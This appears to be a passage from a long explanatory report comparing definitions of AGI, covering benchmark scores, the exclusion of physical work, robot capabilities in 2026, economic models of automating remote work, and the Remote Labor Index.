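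So far this is a plan for a measurement. The profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest to build the missing tests.

The plan also has a problem with tools. If an AI can search the internet, a question about a historical event measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Without the search engine, testers would be evaluating a system that nobody uses. Burnell and colleagues favour evaluating the whole system, tools included, and giving the human participants the same tools, but they admit that each test will need its own decision. Remote workers look things up too, so this problem hardly arises under the remote-worker definition.

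An AI could also beat 99% of adults at every faculty and still know too little about pensions to work as an actuary, because hardly anyone in a representative sample is an actuary. Burnell and colleagues include legal, financial and medical knowledge under memory, but they compare the AI with the public. They also say that cognitive tests can't replace testing a system on the actual work, and that researchers have yet to show how strongly each faculty affects performance in real jobs.

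### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's, and turns this into a single score using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built that theory using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which test results rise and fall together across many people and attributes them to a shared ability.

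The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and gives each one 10 points. An AI that scores 100% is an AGI. These are the results for two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | What testers look for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
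| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, working out unstated rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
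| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the project page of *A Definition of AGI* still listed no score for a model newer than GPT-5. The 57% score is therefore for a model from 2025 and doesn't measure the state of AI in late 2026.

The total score is less informative than the scores for individual abilities. An AI with full marks for everything except long-term memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI. But if it had no other way to keep information, its manager would have to explain the company's bookkeeping conventions again every morning.

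An AI model that can't form lasting memories might still keep track of its work through its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness can save notes to a file and show them to the model the next day. *A Definition of AGI* aims to measure underlying abilities and tries not to give credit for "compensatory strategies", so a strict tester might give a system no points for memory storage even if it had used its notes to do a remote job well for a year. If the system could do every other remote job this way too, it would be an AGI under the remote-worker definition despite scoring below 100%.

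Conversely, an AI could score 100% and still be unable to do a patent lawyer's job, since a well-educated adult usually can't draft a patent. The paper describes its definition as one of "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and the score does not directly predict automation.

The best reason to test abilities separately is that the results can explain a failure. A low mark for memory shows developers what to work on, and it doesn't depend on which jobs exist in a given year. However, the approach relies on a model of the mind that psychologists built from human data. An adult who can do calculus can almost certainly count the chairs in a photograph, so designers of intelligence tests for adults don't worry about someone who can do only one of these, but a machine may manage one and fail the other. Human tests may also leave out some abilities because every adult has them. Burnell and colleagues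 acknowledge that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for machines and that machines may have abilities people lack. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that the fields that study human intelligence still don't agree on what it is.

### Powerful AI

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It could use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and work on a task by itself for hours, days or weeks. It would have no body but could operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Developers could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of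 geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's definition combines the working conditions of a remote worker with a standard of intelligence set by Nobel laureates. An AI exactly as good as the median worker in every remote job would meet Altman's version of the remote-worker definition but fall far short of Amodei's, which requires it to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in "most relevant fields". Because "most" does not mean all, an AI could also meet Amodei's definition without being able to do every remote job. It might outperform laureates in biology and mathematics but handle angry customers too badly to keep a job in a call centre. That weakness would matter little for the main subject of Amodei's essay, which is how AI could speed up science and medicine.

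### Learning new skills

According to Burnell and colleagues, Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book included in its description of AGI the ability to learn to solve problems that a system had no information about when its developers built it. The definitions above, based on work and ability, measure what a system can do when it is tested. Another group of researchers thinks that how the system gained those abilities matters more.

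In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data or hand-written rules. Deep Blue was skilled at chess but could not have learned draughts. Chollet therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills on tasks it has not met before. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) adopts this view. Roughly, the measure rises with the skill the system reaches and with how different the new tasks are from anything it has practised, and falls with the amount of built-in knowledge and experience it needed.

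Two programs could start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at sorting invoices, even if one needed 200 examples and the other needed two million. An employer comparing their finished work would see no difference, but the first program was 10,000 times as efficient with examples. Efficiency is harder to compare for a language model, which may learn a company's invoice system from ten examples after reading an enormous amount about accountancy in training. Under Chollet's approach, that reading counts as experience, which is close to Joscha Bach's complaint about models that have to consume the whole internet first.

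Chollet built a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also quote a looser criterion from Chollet, that we will have AGI when it becomes impossible to create benchmarks that are easy for people but impossible for AI. They are sceptical of ARC-AGI, which they think has become one more leaderboard for companies to chase, with a lot of media attention.

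Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a purely mathematical measure in 2007. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it like this:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is one environment, such as a maze, a game of chess or a simulated office. The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in.
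- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is never more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.
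- Σ means that one adds up the weighted rewards from all the environments, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the total, the agent's "universal intelligence".

Suppose there are two environments, one with a shortest program of 10 bits and the other with one of 20 bits. The first has a weight of 1/1,024 and the second a weight of about one in a million. An agent that collects 0.9 in the first and nothing in the second scores about 0.00088. An agent that collects 0.5 in the first and a perfect 1 in the second scores about 0.00049, because its success in the more complex environment adds only about 0.000001.

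The formula captures learning because the agent starts without knowing what kind of environment it is in or what earns reward there. It can collect a high reward across many environments only by working these out from its observations. A large part of the formula's appeal is that it contains no reference to humans, jobs or cultures, so it would apply equally to a person, an octopus or a program.

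This measure has practical drawbacks. No program can calculate K(μ) for every environment, so researchers can only approximate the score, and the exact weights depend on the programming language they use to measure length. The formula sets no threshold for AGI. It also gives very little weight to anything as complicated as a job. If the shortest program that simulates an accounting office is a million bits long, the office's weight is 2^(−1,000,000), and an agent could be useless there without noticeably lowering its score. A defender could plausibly reply that an agent good at learning thousands of simpler environments would probably learn the office too, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

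Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite universal intelligence as an example of a definition with hidden value judgements. Calling an agent intelligent implies that some abilities are desirable, and defining intelligence with a statistic or a formula does not remove that judgement. Here the judgement is in the weights, because somebody chose to count simple environments more than complicated ones.

### Doing every job or learning any job

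The remote-worker definition is mostly about doing tasks, and Chollet's is about learning them.

An AI might start with roughly the knowledge of a school leaver and be able to learn any remote job to a professional standard in two weeks. It would fail a strict test of jobs on its first day because it couldn't do any of them yet. But if there are 1,000 remote occupations, its owner could train 1,000 copies at once, one for each, and cover every job within two weeks. It seems perverse to say that the system became AGI during those two weeks when nobody had improved its design. This is a good argument for letting the AI train before the test, as Altman's and Ng's versions do.

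An AI could pass a test of all 1,000 occupations on the list and still be slow to learn anything new. This could happen if its developers trained it on records from people in each occupation until it was as good as the professionals. Someone who defines AGI by learning would say it has only memorised a huge number of answers. An employer who needs an accountant might reasonably not care, since the AI can already do the work.

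The second AI falls behind when work changes. Suppose that new kinds of job replace 3% of remote work each year, and that developers need two years of records from people doing a new job before they can train the AI for it. People would then still be doing about 6% of remote work at any given time. The AI would always meet a definition tied to the original list of jobs, but it would never be able to do 99% of the jobs that exist at any given time.

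Such an AI also probably couldn't do all the jobs on the original list, because many remote jobs consist largely of learning. A market researcher has to study an unfamiliar product every month, a tax lawyer has to read new statutes, and a journalist may have to learn a subject and explain it the same day. An AI that did all these jobs as well as professionals would have to be a fairly good learner, so the two kinds of definition overlap more than the imaginary cases suggest.

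They don't overlap completely, because an AI can learn something temporarily without retaining it. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from material in the current conversation. A model may pick up a client's preferences from a document and lose them when the conversation ends. They say AI systems should be able to learn and retain new knowledge and skills over time in order to behave robustly. Saved notes can help with preferences, but it is less clear that they can replace the skill an actuary develops over years of practice.

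Current ability is a better guide than the ability to learn for predicting which jobs AI could take over next year, and it is easier to check. The ability to learn matters more over decades, because much of the future work will be something nobody does now.

### Should people stop using the term?

Because there are so many incompatible definitions, some researchers have given up on the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the most developed case for doing so. They argue that, besides creating the false appearance of agreement described in the first section, AGI makes for bad science, because no experiment can refute a claim about progress towards something that nobody has specified. They say the term also lets incentives such as profit determine the field's goals, and encourages what they call "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what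 it is for. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which a system that is supposed to do everything does not have. Finally, they object that a few well-funded companies set a goal that is supposed to serve everybody, with little input from other disciplines or from the people it will affect.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They concede that Morris and colleagues made some progress on this by separating several disagreements that people usually treat as one, and that they cannot rule out further success. But people who want AGI as a goal usually want one grand aim for the whole field, whereas Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want many specific ones. They also think the word has gathered so much cultural meaning that a careful definition won't stop people from projecting their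 hopes and fears onto it.

They propose that if the field must have a single aim, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That is hardly more precise than AGI. They argue that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs, but these work much better for a hearing aid or a payroll program than for the aim of an entire field. The remote-worker definition answers part of their complaint, since the claim that an AI can do 99% of the remote jobs of 2023 is specific enough to be proved false. It doesn't address their worry that paid work is a poor measure of what matters.

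The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further, arguing in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that "artificial intelligence" is itself a marketing term for a collection of different technologies. If they are right, a better definition of AGI would not help, because there is no single technology that AGI could be a general version of.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object to the word "AGI" for nearly the opposite reason. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they treat very capable AI as a serious matter of national security and find "superintelligence" a clearer term. They have a point, because if an AI far surpasses everyone at almost every cognitive task, it no longer matters whether we compare it with the median worker or the best professional. But "superintelligence" doesn't help describe the period before that, when AI might already be doing a large share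 of office work. Hendrycks and Schmidt evidently still saw some use for "AGI", since both co-authored *A Definition of AGI* later the same year.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended vague terms in 2026 by comparing AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a drive. The region around San Francisco has no exact border, and people may disagree about whether a particular town belongs to it, but someone driving from New York can still head west, estimate how long the trip will take and notice whether they are getting closer. The vagueness becomes a problem near the end of the drive, or when something depends on exactly when the border is crossed. OpenAI and Microsoft had made billions of dollars depend on when AGI was reached, and after trying a profit threshold and a panel of experts, they settled on dates instead.

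## Why leave out physical work and robots, and how much does that leave out?

The remote-worker definition covers only work that people can do through a computer, so an AI could meet it without being able to do physical tasks such as carrying a box. How much this leaves out depends on which jobs count as remote. Estimates of the remote share of U.S. jobs range from about one in eight to more than one in three.

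### How much work is remote

The best-known estimate dates from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments needed to know how many people could keep working under stay-at-home orders. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of surveys about nearly 1,000 occupations. They chose 15 conditions, any one of which ruled out working from home. For example, an occupation was ruled out if most of its workers were outdoors every day, if they used email less than once a month, or if handling objects was very important to the job. Occupations that met none of the conditions counted as ones that people could do entirely at home.

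Dingel and Neiman then added up the workers in those occupations. They found that 37% of US jobs could be done at home. These jobs tend to pay more than the rest, so they accounted for 46% of all wages. They call the 37% an upper bound because their conditions ignore many things that make working from home difficult but not impossible.

Epoch AI analyzed the same database more finely by having the language model GPT-4o label each task as remote or not. GPT-4o labeled about 34% of tasks as remote, but only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote. The 13% figure counts each occupation once, however many people work in it, so it isn't directly comparable with Dingel and Neiman's share of jobs.

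Fewer people work remotely than could. In *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed US employees over the year to August 2026 and found that 12% of full-time employees were fully remote, 26% split their week between home and the workplace, and 62% were always on site. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average weekly hours of work and percent of hours teleworked* (2026) reports that Americans did 15.5% of their working hours at home in March 2026.

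Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that OpenAI originally used "AGI" to mean a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He called dropping the physical tasks "a pretty major concession" and guessed that knowledge work people could do from home was 10% to 20% of the economy. That is close to the share of work people now do remotely, but probably too low for the share they could do remotely, especially when measured by wages. Even on Dingel and Neiman's generous figures, though, limiting the definition to remote work leaves out more than half of all pay.

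Limiting the definition to remote work leaves out a larger share of jobs in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman applied their US classification to 85 other countries and found that people could do over 40% of jobs from home in Sweden and the United Kingdom, but under 25% in Mexico and Turkey.

### What counts as a remote job

The gap between possible and actual remote work varies widely. The table compares Dingel and Neiman's shares with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *52.5 percent of workers in financial activities teleworked in June 2026* (2026).

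| Industry | Jobs people could do at home | Workers who teleworked all their hours, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Educational services | 83% | 7.1% |
| Professional and technical services | 80% | 32.1% |
| Finance and insurance | 76% | 31.7% |
| Information | 72% | 25.1% |
| Health care and social assistance | 25% | 9.2% |
| Construction | 19% | 3.5% |
| Accommodation and food services | 4% | 1.6% |

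Schools account for the largest gap. A teacher of six-year-olds does in-person work such as breaking up fights, tying shoelaces and noticing who hasn't eaten. Dingel and Neiman's method still classed 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible in April 2020, when many schools were teaching online. If teaching doesn't count as remote, the share of jobs that people can do at home falls by about six percentage points, to 31%.

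Other jobs have legal or personal parts that a list of physical conditions misses. The method classed 97% of legal jobs as doable at home, whereas Dingel and Neiman's own judgement, which they used as a check, gave 84%. A lawyer can draft a contract anywhere but may have to appear in court, where a licence is required. Karpathy gives radiology as an example of a job that is more complex than it looks from outside. Computers became very good at recognising what is in a scan, but radiologists also deal with patients and do much else, and their number has grown.

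A strict reading of "entirely through a computer" excludes any job with even one part that can't be done that way. The remote-worker definition would then cover the 12% of employees who are fully remote and leave out the 26% who work remotely for only part of the week, although much of what they do is ordinary computer work. Among Americans who teleworked at all in March 2026, about a third of working hours were still away from home.

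Some of those hours could be worked remotely. Barrero and colleagues found that employers offer fewer fully remote jobs than employees want, so some people commute only because their manager prefers it. The 12% is therefore probably too low a measure of what people could do remotely, and the 37% is too high.

The share also changes over time. Dingel and Neiman cite a 2018 survey in which under a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day. By 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), 35% of employed people did at least some of their work at home on the days they worked. A list of remote jobs from 2018 would have made the definition easier to meet than one from 2025.

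### The case for leaving robots out

Building a mind and building a body are different engineering problems. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out, the robot can no longer lift boxes, but nobody would say it has become less intelligent. If the definition of AGI includes physical work, an AI can therefore fail to qualify because of its robot's batteries or joints.

People don't need a working body to be intelligent. Stephen Hawking did physics for decades while almost completely paralysed. He could not have washed dishes or laid bricks, but he clearly had general intelligence.

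Leaving out robots is also practical because software can spread much faster than machines. Once an AI can do an accountant's job, its owner can run as many copies as the available computers can handle, but somebody has to build every robot. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that Chinese companies shipped about 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and expected to ship 62,500 in 2026. If shipments doubled every year after that, they would not reach 100 million a year until about 2037. An employer or a government preparing for AI that can do office work would want to know when it arrives, but if the definition of AGI also required physical work, AI would not meet it until years later.

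In CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, Patel uses both kinds of definition. His ultimate standard is an AI that can do about 98% of all jobs as well, as fast and as cheaply as a person. For debates about the near future, he prefers an AI that can automate 95% of white-collar work, because there is a clear path to it and robotics is slower.

### The case for keeping physical work in

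In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that people don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people are bad at it and find it impressive.

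If Moravec was right, a definition restricted to office work covers the abilities that are easiest for machines and leaves out much of what human brains are best at. Even an everyday task like picking up an egg depends mostly on the brain, which has to judge the egg's weight and texture, adjust the grip within a fraction of a second, and notice if the egg starts to slip.

This weakens the argument from paralysis. Hawking could not move his hands, but he could look at an untidy kitchen and explain which cupboard probably held the cups and how to carry four of them at once. An AI that couldn't do this would lack some understanding as well as a body, and the comparison with Hawking only justifies overlooking the lack of a body.

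Leaving out physical work also conflicts with the history of the term. Mark Gubrud's original examples of AGI included running a mine, and Nils Nilsson's employment test included washing dishes. By Dingel and Neiman's figures, at least 63% of American jobs can't be done from home. It would be odd to call an AI that could do none of those jobs a replacement for human labour, although it could still replace a great many employees.

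### Tests that need a body

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a physical test called the coffee test, in which a machine has to go into a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It must find the kitchen, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. Each step is easy for most adults, but kitchens differ, so the machine can't just repeat a fixed set of movements.

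The coffee test is a good test of perception and common sense but a weak test of generality. A company could train a robot in 10,000 kitchens until it made excellent coffee in any kitchen, and the robot might still be unable to iron a shirt.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by combining a physical task with several others. Its question about the first general AI system requires a single system to hold a long conversation that judges can't tell from a human one, answer exam questions in many subjects, and solve programming problems. The same system must also assemble a detailed model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari or equivalent, from instructions written for people.

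The clause about the car applies to a system with "appropriate actuators", meaning suitable arms and hands. The system can therefore use the best hardware available, so the test is mainly whether it can understand the instructions and control the movements. An AI that could do every remote job but couldn't fit a tiny wheel onto an axle would meet the remote-worker definition and fail this one.

### What robots could do in 2026

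The most useful evidence comes from tests in places where the robot hasn't practised. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes one that the robot maker Figure published in September 2026. Figure had its humanoid robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for robots that Figure had trained without its dataset of human behaviour.

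The improvement is large, but Figure ran the test itself, and the robots had already practised the same chores elsewhere, so the result measures how well they cope with a new home, not whether they can learn a new chore. They also still failed at nearly half of the chores, which is too many for a paid cleaner.

Robots are more reliable in factories, where the work changes less. In 2025, a Figure robot at BMW's South Carolina plant placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours. *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Centrum.cz article in Czech on humanoids in car factories, notes that the robot repeated the same operation the whole time, placing about one part every 50 seconds. Humanoids slow down or stop when a part changes or lies in an unexpected position.

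A robot with a high success rate can still be slow. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the Chinese company Aitu claims that its robots succeed 97% of the time at separating pieces of fabric, for a single product and type of cloth. A month earlier, 潮新闻's Chinese news report *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) quoted Aitu's chief executive as saying the robot was 20% to 30% as efficient as a person. At a trade fair, the robot took ten seconds just to bring a piece of cloth to the table.

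City News Service gives a similar figure for the Kuavo humanoids in a Chinese car-parts factory, which take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. A fixed robotic arm takes ten seconds but has trouble when the line switches to a different part, which is why the factory wants humanoids. The humanoids needed about 15,000 rounds of grip training before they could hold the parts steadily.

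A slow robot can still be worth buying if it works long hours. According to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*, the robot maker AGIBOT proposes measuring useful work as the number of robots times their hours of independent work times their efficiency. If a Kuavo robot is 40% as fast as a worker but runs for 20 hours a day, it does as much as a person working a full eight-hour shift. Some robots are even faster than people at one task. The G2 robot needs as little as 12.9 seconds to tap a hole in a seat-belt part, compared with about 18 for a worker, according to company figures in Xinhua's report.

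Each of these factory robots does one task, or a few closely related ones, that it was prepared for. Xinhua itself says they are "not yet general-purpose workers". None is close to being able to do whatever physical job an employer gives it.

### Could AI keep going without people?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debated self-sufficient AI, a milestone that requires far more than doing office work or making a cup of coffee. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, uses the term for AI systems that, even if every human died, could maintain their power plants, repair their robots, mine quartz, make new chips and keep increasing their numbers.

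Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra's 2023 forecast for AI that could replace nearly all remote workers was about 2036, so she now expects a much harder milestone by roughly the same date.

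Much of their disagreement concerns why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the AI controlling the robots, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robot bodies useful quite suddenly, and factories already produce them by the thousand. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A prototype robot, by contrast, might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days.

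Lee also expects the last few percent of a job to take a long time to automate. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly, and it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. For most factory tasks, a simple machine can do 90% of the work if a person brings it the parts, so companies have little reason to buy a humanoid robot for the rest. But the remaining human work is spread across the world, and a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its tasks needs that person on site.

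Even a perfect robot might not know how to do a job. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Other people might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists knew things about particular machines that nobody had written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error.

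The evidence from 2026 fits parts of both positions. Figure's improvement from 9% to 56% came from better training data, with other training conditions the same, which supports Cotra's view that brains have been a large part of the problem. But the Kuavo robots succeed at their task more than 98% of the time and are still less than half as fast as a worker, which could be due to their bodies, their software or both.

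Lee and Cotra largely agree on what would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies build and how good the robots are, and Lee would look especially at cost and ease of repair. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Cotra also wants someone to count the people that current AI systems depend on. She guesses there are tens of millions.

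### Remote control, human hands and robot design

Operating a robot over the internet is a remote job under the definition, even though the result is physical. People already do this work. Market Business News reports that buyers of NEO, a $20,000 home robot from 1X, can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores. An AI that meets the definition has to be able to do that job as well as the expert does.

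If robot bodies became good enough for people to lay bricks from home, bricklaying would be a remote job, and an AI would have to do it too to count as AGI. Most physical work could eventually re-enter the definition this way. Limiting the definition to jobs that were remote in 2023 or 2025 prevents this, because hardly anyone laid bricks from home in those years.

Remote control could also help answer Cotra's question about bodies and brains. A skilled person and an AI could each operate the same robot. If the person can make the bed and the AI can't, the robot's body is good enough and the problem is the AI. If neither can, the AI may not be what's holding the robot back.

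Instead of using robots, an AI could direct people to do physical work. Cotra describes workers without special skills who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people would refuse to live that way. But Cotra suggests that thousands of workers might be enough to sustain a population of AIs if millions of robots did the rest, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions.

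Giving the instructions is remote work, as when an engineer talks a mechanic through a repair by phone. The AI replaces the person who knows what to do, but the employer still has to pay someone to do the physical work. Some skills also can't be fully explained in words. According to the Chinese report on humanoids, experienced mechanics adjust the angle of a badly made nut by hand before they tighten it. A beginner told to do this through an earpiece might still strip the thread.

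Designing a better robot is also mostly remote work, since engineers do much of it on a computer, but building and testing the prototype has to be done in person. An AI that designed an excellent robotic hand would have done an engineer's job, but that wouldn't enable it to do a plumber's job, though the design might lead sooner to another machine that could.

In each of these cases, the sensible rule is to count only the part of the work done through a computer, as an employer would when dividing the pay.

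### If only remote work becomes cheap

A new kitchen might cost $30,000, with $3,000 for the design and $27,000 for materials and fitting. If AI made the design free, the price would fall by only 10%. People would probably order more kitchens, and some designers might retrain as fitters, but the number of kitchens installed would still depend on how many people can fit them.

Whether the whole economy works like this depends on how easily remote work can replace physical work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma). Epoch AI uses farming as an example of σ below 1. Mechanisation made farming vastly more productive, but people can only eat so much, so farming shrank to 1% or 2% of the US economy. Epoch AI's example of σ above 1 is the British textile industry, which grew into a larger part of the economy when power looms made cloth cheap.

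Epoch AI estimated the effect of automating all remote work with a standard formula for economic output:

Y = A × [α × R^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is total output, and A is the general level of technology.
- R is the amount of remote work and N the amount of non-remote work.
- α is the initial weight of remote work, which Epoch AI sets at 0.34, its share of remote tasks.
- ρ sets how easily one kind of work replaces the other, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

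Epoch AI assumes that AI multiplies the amount of remote work by between 100 and 1,000, and that half of the displaced remote workers move to non-remote jobs. In its pessimistic case, the elasticity of substitution between remote and non-remote work (σ) is 0.5 and US output roughly doubles, which would mean growth of more than 7% a year if it happened over a decade. In its optimistic case, σ is 10 and output grows more than tenfold, which would mean more than 25% a year over the same period.

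The formula also shows who would be paid. These are approximate results for 100 times as much remote work, if every kind of work earns what one more unit of it adds to output:

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.9 times as high | 31 times as high |
| Share of income going to remote work (34% at first) | Under 1% | 96% |
| Pay of a non-remote worker | 2.3 times as high | 1.4 times as high |

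In the pessimistic case, the economy grows less, but physical workers such as plumbers do better than in the optimistic case. Remote work becomes so cheap that almost all income goes to the people who do the scarce physical work, and their pay rises faster than total output. In the optimistic case, the economy becomes enormous, but nearly all the income goes to those who supply remote work, by then mainly the owners of the AI.

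Epoch AI considers the optimistic case more likely. Its main evidence is the pandemic, when about a third of American workers moved to remote work and output fell by only about 9%. It also uses estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. These mostly put σ between 1 and 3, and perhaps at 4 after correcting for publication bias.

The pandemic is weak evidence for such a large claim. The work that moved online was the easiest to move. The government also spent heavily to support the economy. Epoch AI acknowledges that official statistics may have missed a fall in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video. Above all, the pandemic rearranged existing workers, whereas the model adds a hundred times as much remote work. Employers would make the easy substitutions first, so σ would probably fall as remote work became more abundant.

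In a 2020 article for the economics network CEPR, Dingel and Neiman similarly warned that jobs people can do at home and jobs they can't are likely to depend on each other, so the share of jobs doesn't give the share of output. The pessimistic case is not a true minimum, because if the two kinds of work couldn't replace each other at all, the formula would allow output to rise by only about 26%, all of it from displaced workers moving into physical jobs.

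Mainstream forecasts are far lower than either of Epoch AI's cases, mostly because they assume much less automation. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) estimates that AI will make US output 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would otherwise have been. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models AI that automates a growing share of cognitive work. In the most modest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. These forecasts don't contradict Epoch AI's estimate, because AI that speeds up half of an accountant's tasks, for example, is far less capable than AI that can do every remote job.

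## How can one test whether an AI can do any remote job?

Nobody can try out an AI in every remote job. More than 100 occupations are remote even by Epoch AI's strict count, and each includes many different positions. An accountant at a shipping company, for example, may do very different daily work from an accountant at a hospital. Every test therefore uses a sample of work, and the reliability of its result depends on how well that sample represents remote jobs as a whole.

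### Why a sample can mislead

An AI that can't do every remote job could still pass a test on a random sample of them by chance. To be 95% confident that it can do at least 99% of remote jobs, testers would need to see it succeed at about 300 randomly chosen jobs in a row, because an AI that could do exactly 99% would have only about a 5% chance of doing that (0.99^300). Thirty successes in a row would support a claim of only 90% at the same confidence level.

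A bigger sample solves that problem, but it doesn't help if the testers can use only certain kinds of work. A test item needs clear instructions, a folder with the necessary files, and a result that somebody can grade. Reconciling a bank statement fits this format, but getting an explanation out of a reluctant supplier or remembering what the auditor objected to last year doesn't. Even 10,000 items in this format will leave out those parts of the accountant's job.

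Researchers also disagree about which work to sample. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their test covers fields where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models, but it doesn't suit the remote-worker definition, because an AI that designed excellent chips but couldn't handle a letting agent's correspondence wouldn't qualify.

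### The Remote Labor Index

The test whose name comes closest to the definition is the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) hired freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and bought samples of projects they had already completed. They collected 550 projects and ended up with 240, including a few from other sources. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

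The projects took the professionals 29 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives some examples. One is to build a 3D model of a set of earbuds and animate five of its features, and another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments.

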